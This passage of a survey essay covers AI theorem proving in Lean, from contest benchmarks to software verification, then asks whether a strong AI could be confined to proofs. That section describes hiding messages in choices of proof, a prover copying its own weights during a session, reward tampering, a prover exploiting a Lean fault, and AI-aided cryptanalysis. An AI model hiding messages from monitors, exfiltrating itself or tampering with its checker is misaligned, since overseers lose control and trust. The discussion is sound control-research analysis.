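| AlphaProof, Aristotle, Seed-Prover | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Lean | Lean, if it corrects its proofs | Lean |
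| Hilbert, LEAP, Magenta | No training of their own | Lean and language models | Lean |
| Claude's Fermat proof | Not public | Lean | Lean |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Not public | Not reported | Lean |
| Nemotron | A language model's grades | Its own grades | Olympiad graders |

The effect of using Lean as a reward is hard to isolate. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's miniF2F score by only 1.2 points. Seed-Prover 1.5 improved far more, but ByteDance measured that improvement on the training problems. Neither team trained a second copy of its model with a different reward.

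Nemotron shows that a system trained with a fallible reward can win a gold medal. Moshkov and colleagues trained one version on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts, with another language model judging the proofs. Its proofs improved quickly. Grading prose proofs also takes a lot of computation during a search. In the contest, Nemotron began each problem with 384 proofs and 16 judgments of each, or 6,144 judgments. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave full marks.

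These grades were close to the official ones, but errors remained. Nemotron's own grades and those of a separate panel of models both implied about 32 points, two more than the official score. The difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Adding more models does not help if they all miss the same mistake.

*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the effect of Lean during a search. It describes a system that starts from a problem in prose. One model finds an answer, another writes a formal statement, and a specialized prover writes the Lean proof. A language model judges whether the statement is faithful and, if the proof fails, whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. In one school contest problem, the system first derived π⁷ where the correct answer contained π⁶. After the proof failed, the system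 went back to the mathematics and corrected the power.

Magenta proved one of the six problems of the 2026 olympiad when it made 8 to 16 independent attempts at each, and all six when it used Lean's error messages to correct earlier attempts. On 30 easier contest problems, it proved 29 the first way and 30 the second. This pattern fits the probabilities. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 16 attempts have only about a 1.6% chance of producing a correct proof for Lean to identify. Error messages help because Magenta uses them to change its next attempt.

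The comparison has two weaknesses. The corrected runs may have used more computing than the independent attempts, because they needed an average of 5.7 new derivations per problem, plus repairs to the Lean code. The result also does not show that a 7-billion-parameter model can solve a whole olympiad by itself, because a model of that size found the answers but a separate model trained for Lean wrote the proofs.

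In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, throughout and gave it one aid at a time on 100 PutnamBench problems. Lean's error messages helped most, followed by a memory of earlier attempts, and then by tools for searching Mathlib and the web. When the model kept its own notes, it proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than when it had a record of its last five attempts.

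A final check lets other people trust a proof without reading it, provided that the formal statement is faithful to the original problem, but it cannot improve the proof. Leang and colleagues tested this condition by removing the judge that compares each formal statement with the original problem. Without the judge, the system certified answers to 11 of 30 contest problems, and five of those answers were wrong. With the judge, it certified 19, all correctly.

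Formally certifying a result can take much less time than finding it. According to OpenAI's account, which Jiang and colleagues summarize, about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

### Exact feedback or better models?

There are two main explanations for the rise in results since 2024. One is that formal checking gave exact feedback and took little compute, so provers could improve by using more compute to learn from millions of attempts. The other is that general language models became better at mathematics, and Lean mainly filtered out their errors.

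| Olympiad | Proofs mainly in Lean | Proofs in prose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof solved three problems in days, for 28 points with AlphaGeometry 2 | No comparable result |
| 2025 | Aristotle and Seed-Prover solved five problems | OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five problems within the students' time limit |
| 2026 | AxiomProver, Magenta and EasyProver, the Fable 5 scaffold by Ganguly and colleagues, solved all six | RedNote and Huawei reported 42 points, and Nemotron scored 30 |

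The Lean systems lost their lead within a year. They would probably have kept it if exact feedback were the main cause, so this favors the explanation based on better models. But the companies do not say how much formal mathematics they trained their general models on. If those models learned from proofs that Lean had checked, Lean contributed to the prose results too.

Tests that change the model or the scaffold separately are more informative. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on written proofs for the 2026 olympiad, first in each company's own coding agent and then in a scaffold called AutoFyn. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both setups. None of the 18 runs by models below the frontier solved Problem 3, with or without AutoFyn, so the scaffold could not fully make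 up for a weaker model. Other models audited the proofs, and three former olympiad medalists reviewed the audits.

The same pattern appeared on the OEIS conjectures, where Claude Opus 4.8 with basic tools did far better than AlphaProof Nexus had. Both systems could use Lean, so Lean alone cannot explain the difference.

Exact feedback matters more as proofs get longer. Suppose a model gets each lemma right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, and the proof needs all of them. The 52 theorems in AxiomProver's proof of Putnam problem A5 would then have about a 95% chance of being error-free. For the 29,511 theorems in Claude's Fermat proof, the chance would be about one in seven trillion. A proof that long therefore depends on removing errors, and a checker that finds each one as it occurs lets the model repair it and continue.

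Better general models probably explain most of the rise in contest scores since 2025. Exact feedback from formal checking helped smaller models keep up and made very long proofs practical. It was also central to AlphaProof, which achieved its results when general models could barely write Lean.

Researchers could test this in a controlled experiment by training two copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computing, rewarding one through Lean and the other through a language model's grades, then testing both on new problems in Lean and in prose. If ability grows with computing because the feedback is exact, the copy trained with Lean should pull further ahead as training continues, even in prose. If general ability matters more, the copies should stay close, and a newer base model should beat both. The olympiad can no longer settle the question because systems of both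 kinds now get full marks.

### Outside contest mathematics

Training on Lean proofs can produce a narrower skill than contest scores suggest. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, which builds many basic concepts from scratch, with restatements that use Mathlib's definitions. Both versions involve the same mathematics, but the provers had trained mostly on Mathlib.

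| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 |
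| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 |

The general models lost about 17 points on average, and each lost less than any of the specialized provers. With Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 beat all the provers using a sixteenth as many attempts. Restating theorems faithfully was also hard. Human reviewers had to correct 33 of the 150 Mathlib versions that GPT-5.1 had approved as equivalent.

Problems in applied mathematics often require a formula or a method as well as a proof. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of minimizing a quadratic function. In one variable, x² − 6x is smallest at x = 3. If the formal statement says only that a minimum exists, a prover can prove it by citing a general theorem, without finding where the minimum is. The paper's benchmark therefore requires the model to define the solution first and then prove that it is correct.

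On these tasks, general models consistently outperformed specialized provers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to "tactical overfitting", meaning that training on proofs weakened the provers' ability to follow other instructions. That is plausible, but general models also tend to be much larger, which could explain part of the gap.

Textbook exercises add another difficulty because they rely on definitions and facts from earlier in the chapter. For *CAM-Bench*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restored this context and turned 778 exercises in optimization and numerical methods into 1,000 Lean theorems. Many of the theorems need elementary results that Mathlib does not contain in a usable form. The models often lost track of local assumptions, failed to apply simple results, or could not manage long proofs.

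Even successful proofs can be clumsy. Pham and colleagues found that, on classical theorems and their supporting lemmas, a typical successful proof by Goedel-Prover-V2 was about 16 times as long as the human one, and a typical one by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was about eight times as long.

### Proofs about software

The same methods can prove that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. For this kind of proof, Ganguly and colleagues report near-perfect scores but also a test that is far from solved. EasyProver counts a task as resolved if it proves or refutes the formal claim.

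| Benchmark | Earlier results | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 programming tasks | 96.8% (Aristotle), 100% (Aleph) | 100% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks on classical algorithms | 62.3% | 100% |
| NTP4VC, 600 conditions from real software | At most 3.0% | 99.5% |
| CLEVER, verified programming | 54.0% of 161 tasks | 79.0% of 143 tasks |
| AEGIS, 2,000 claims about translated programs | New benchmark | 52.7% |

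The large jump on NTP4VC doesn't measure the effect of Lean, because the earlier models had one or eight attempts at each condition, while EasyProver can start hundreds of agents on a hard proof. Ganguly and colleagues also did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, without their scaffold.

AEGIS was created because the older tests had become too easy. An AI agent writes Rust solutions to programming puzzles, and a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean. Another agent writes claims about each program, and EasyProver must prove those claims as written.

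These proofs must handle details that ordinary mathematics ignores. Suppose a program averages two whole numbers by adding them and dividing by two. If both numbers are three billion, their average fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer but their sum does not, so the program fails. A proof must show that such inputs cannot occur, or the claim must exclude them.

Given 30 minutes per claim, EasyProver proved 84.1% of the claims about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that set out a full contract for the program. Some of the unproved claims may be false, and others may only need more time. Even so, the results show that near-perfect scores on older software benchmarks do not carry over to every new program.

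### Questions, definitions and theories

No system in these tests had to decide what was worth proving. For its October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and selected which results to publish. Gemini helped choose the OEIS conjectures for AlphaProof Nexus, but only from existing questions.

Some systems do invent statements. Seed-Prover proposes thousands of conjectures about a hard problem and evaluates them by whether they help with a proof. Self-play Theorem Prover creates theorems for its own training, favoring those it can only just prove. Neither criterion measures whether mathematicians would learn anything from a statement.

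AI systems also write definitions. The classification of finite simple groups in Lean relied on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions. Before formalizing a research paper, a tool called Theo defines the concepts that Mathlib lacks, then proves simple lemmas to test whether a definition behaves as intended. Most of these definitions formalize concepts that people had already invented. The set of primes Aristotle introduced in its proof of Problem 3 of the 2025 olympiad was closer to an invention, though it was used only there.

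The Riemann proof is the best sign so far that AI may contribute more than solutions to individual problems. Its chain of theta lifts was a new method for a famous problem, but it came from a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude, and mathematicians do not yet know where else it applies.

Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter experiment, the "AlphaZero Test". A prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to the theory that people used to prove it. In its original form, the conjecture concerns the product

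q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…

Multiplying this out gives q − 24q² + 252q³ and so on. The conjecture says that for every prime p, the coefficient of qᵖ has size at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974, using a large body of geometry developed for other questions. A prover without that theory would have to rebuild much of it or find a different proof. Jiang and colleagues found no report that anyone had run the test.

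Another possible test of an invented definition is whether it simplifies several problems that played no part in creating or scoring it. Lean could check the resulting proofs, but not whether the definition is useful. It would accept a definition of "a number whose last digit is 7" just as it would accept one of "a prime number". Theory building therefore lacks the exact reward that worked so well for proofs, and training would need some other way to judge which ideas are worth developing.

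## Whether a strong AI could be confined to proofs

Nobody has to trust the author of a formal proof, because a kernel can check it. Some AI safety researchers hope to use this fact to get valuable work from systems that would otherwise be too dangerous to run. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The system's only output is a proof.
2. A simple program can judge the proof without trusting the system that wrote it.
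3. The system therefore needs no goals about the world outside mathematics.
4. It could still become far better than people at valuable work.
5. So people could have much of the benefit of a very strong AI without the danger.

The idea of confining a strong AI to proofs grew out of work on oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but would still be dangerous. Later designs limit an oracle to very short answers, or have it choose its answers as if nobody would read them.

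Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers extreme versions of such restrictions. Alice proposes a series of designs meant to be safe, and Bob finds a flaw in each. When she seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, he worries about radio waves from its transistors. She limits the answers to a few bits, and he points out that their timing also carries information. When she wants to ask which of two policies is better, he replies that a hostile AI could steer the future with its answer.

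In Alice's last design, the AI uses standard set theory to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but calls it useless.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build a larger plan on the same fact. They argue that people can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it shares human goals. They want drones, DNA synthesizers and AI chips to refuse any action or program without a proof of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a related family of approaches. Both papers support the claim about checking, but they propose systems that would act in the world within limits set by proofs, not an AI that only produces proofs.

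### Checking the proof and judging the prover

In Alice's final design, people learn one bit per theorem. Real provers output the whole proof, which can carry far more information. Most theorems have many valid proofs and the kernel accepts them all, so a system could hide a message in its choice of proof. If each of the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof allowed one binary choice, those choices could encode about two megabytes of text, the length of three or four novels. Lean files can also contain programs, which is why Buzzard wanted a sandbox before he compiled Claude's Fermat proof.

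A user can solve both problems by exporting the bare proof term, checking it on an isolated machine and keeping only the verdict. Nobody then learns why the theorem is true. Mathematicians would mind this a great deal, but a company that only wants to know whether its chip design is correct might not.

The claim that a simple program can judge proofs holds up well, apart from the kernel errors and misstated theorems described earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the proof system Metamath that is only 300 lines long. They would let AI write code and proofs but never the checker. Lean's developers have already made an exception to this rule, since Claude wrote con-leche, one of the kernels that now ship with Lean. That seems reasonable because con-leche has a consistency proof and runs alongside kernels that people wrote.

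The kernel checks only the proof. Suppose a prover with internet access proves a theorem and, in the same session, copies its own weights to a rented server. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, which is valid and contains no record of what else the system did. For the same reason, a perfect score on PutnamBench is no evidence about how a model would behave with other tools or a different request.

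Tegmark and Omohundro would answer this by requiring a proof about the system's behavior before anyone runs it. They concede that language models look too messy for such a proof, and expect that the powerful systems eventually deployed will generally not be neural networks. Instead, AI would convert what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove that the code is safe. The strong provers of 2024 to 2026 all rely on neural networks, and their developers report no such conversion. For now, the safety of a proof-only system would therefore depend on what its computer can access, which Lean does not address.

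### A narrow prover or a general model

AlphaProof is the best evidence that a prover doesn't need goals about the world. Its small network acts only by proposing tactics, and its reward depends only on finishing proofs quickly. It may have learned some facts about people in pretraining, but it didn't need them to prove theorems.

Even so, AlphaProof relied on the general model Gemini to prepare its training problems and propose answers at the olympiad. A defender of the argument can reply that Gemini mostly helped with preparation. Once people have a stock of formal problems, they can switch the general model off and run the narrow one alone. The general model can also be weak, since Gemini's many translation errors did little harm in training, and a weak general model is easier to control than a strong one.

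Even a reward that depends only on proofs can teach a system the wrong thing. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI may maximize its reward by taking control of the mechanism that provides it. DeepSeek's small prover did a milder version of this when it exploited a fault in Lean. If a network can only submit tactics, and its developers block the ones that run other programs, such cheating would probably produce a false proof. An agent that can run commands could also tamper with the computer that checks its proofs.

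Most of the leading provers of 2026, such as Aleph and EasyProver, are agents of that sort. They run on general models, write code and use tools. Alice promises not to tell her AI about humans, but these models have already learned from text about people and computers. The provers' scores show what a general model can do in Lean, but not whether a narrow system could do the same.

There is little direct evidence on whether a strong AI could be confined to proofs. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine Erdős statements that a simple Gemini loop proved, but its largest benchmark runs had used nearly 190 times as much computing per problem as it used on these statements. Magenta's small models proved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, which is encouraging, but they also worked in prose. A fair test would give a narrow prover as much computing as companies now use for general ones, but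 a company whose general model already proves theorems has little commercial reason to run that test.

### How useful proofs alone would be

Bob calls Alice's final design useless because he wants an AI that protects the world from other, more dangerous AIs. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and he asks how that would save the world. She replies that the machine could advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would advance by decades, but thinks his own, the theory of safe AI, would advance by a week or a month, because researchers there spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove.

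Alice then offers to let the AI suggest theorems. Bob likes this even less, because an AI that proposes a framework for building other AIs could hide a harmful trick in it. Having people choose the theorems made the design safe, but it also makes the design weak.

Bob's standard is very high, though. The argument for proof-only AI requires only that a system can be valuable without saving the world. People could also keep choosing the theorems, as they did for nearly all the results in earlier sections. They would lose the AI's ideas about what to study, which may matter more as proving gets easier.

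Verified software is the clearest gain. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: find an algorithm, specify what the program must do, write the program, and prove that it meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI's help. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones, citing seL4, a small operating system kernel that took people enormous effort to verify. EasyProver's results suggest that AI can now do much of the proving, though it resolved only about half of the claims in the newest test.

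The specification remains a weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A verified lock would not have helped, because a proof that a lock opens only for the right code is still valid when that code is eight zeros. A better specification could forbid obvious codes, but someone has to think of including that requirement.

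Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only reliable kind. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently strong AI may find it. The argument is sound in principle for a fully specified computer, but even a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. Their practical advice still holds, since developers can redesign a program until it has a short proof.

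### Proofs about the physical world

Most dangers involve people, machines and materials. Unlike a program's behavior, these are not mathematical objects, so a proof about them needs a mathematical description of them. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include such a description in their approach. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

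A valid proof about a physical system can still give a wrong prediction if it assumes something false about the world. For example, a car that travels at speed v and slows down at a constant rate a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 meters per second on a dry road, where a might be 8 meters per second squared, that is 25 meters. Lean can check the derivation, and a proof from these assumptions that the car always stops within 30 meters would be valid. On ice, where a might be 1, the car needs 200 meters. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the road is false, and Lean's kernel cannot detect that.

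Dalrymple and colleagues' main answer is to make the world model deliberately pessimistic. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overstate the danger. If a car's world model always includes icy roads, the car is safe on ice but must keep a gap of 200 meters even in summer. Their framework also allows several world models at once, and a guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

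Some critics think this cannot work for very capable systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AI would keep its original goal, except for designs that need an infeasible amount of computing.

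The worry about physics seems exaggerated for ordinary engineering, where imperfect models can be good enough. Bridges designed before relativity did not become unsafe when it was discovered. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But a hostile AI, unlike the forces on a bridge, might search for mistakes in the model, and Bob's radio waves from the transistors are the kind of effect that a modeler forgets.

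The gap between what can be proved and what safety requires is widest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a DNA synthesizer that will not run without a proof that its product is safe. Proving that a sequence is absent from a list of known dangerous ones is easy, but proving that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless to people would require a formal model of human biology far better than any that exists. The easier proof is still worth having because it would stop some attacks, but it should not be called a proof of safety.

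### Theorems with harmful uses

Even if the isolation were perfect and the AI had no goals, a person could still use it to do harm by asking it to prove the right theorem. For example, an RSA key, which protects messages and digital signatures, contains a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can forge the owner's signature.

Alice's one-bit design would not prevent this. To factor 91, one can ask whether it has a factor from 2 to 5 (no), then from 6 to 7 (yes), then whether 6 is a factor (no), which leaves 7. For a 1024-bit key, the smaller prime is below 2⁵¹², so 512 yes-or-no answers are enough. Each question is a precise statement to prove or refute. A comment on Arbital describes the same trick for logic puzzles. The AI still has to be able to find the factors, which is the hard part.

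AI has begun to make it easier to attack cryptography. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures with them. Such keys are outdated, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. In July of that year, an Anthropic system and a human researcher found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to CyberScoop, the symmetry halves HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to double in size.

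On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie new encryption standards, along with Lean versions of the proofs. One paper describes how a future quantum computer could attack two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

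The attack is far from practical, since it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the attack matters because its running time grows quasi-polynomially. A typical quasi-polynomial function, n^(log₂ n), rises only from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹ when n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, while 2ⁿ rises from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Larger keys would therefore add much less protection than people had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards.

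A more serious disclosure came days later. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that unreleased models had helped researchers at the two companies find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether formal proof played a part. The technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). US agencies had already said the AI companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

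The news had consequences even without the methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing warnings in which Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Alice's verifier would output something close to the bare fact that a weakness exists, which can move markets and show attackers where to look.

Trusted people could approve each theorem before the AI sees it. That would stop someone from submitting a stranger's RSA key. It would work less well for research on lattices or prime numbers, where nobody may know in advance that a result will lead to an attack.

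A better reply is that defenders need these results too. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. This research can also build confidence in encryption. CIRG considers other results in Anthropic's lattice papers meaningful evidence that encryption based on less structured lattices is secure.

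The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old encryption. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that the replacements could be based on, which would leave defenders with nothing to move to.

New encryption also protects only what people send after they adopt it. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them, and some would still do damage if decrypted ten years later.
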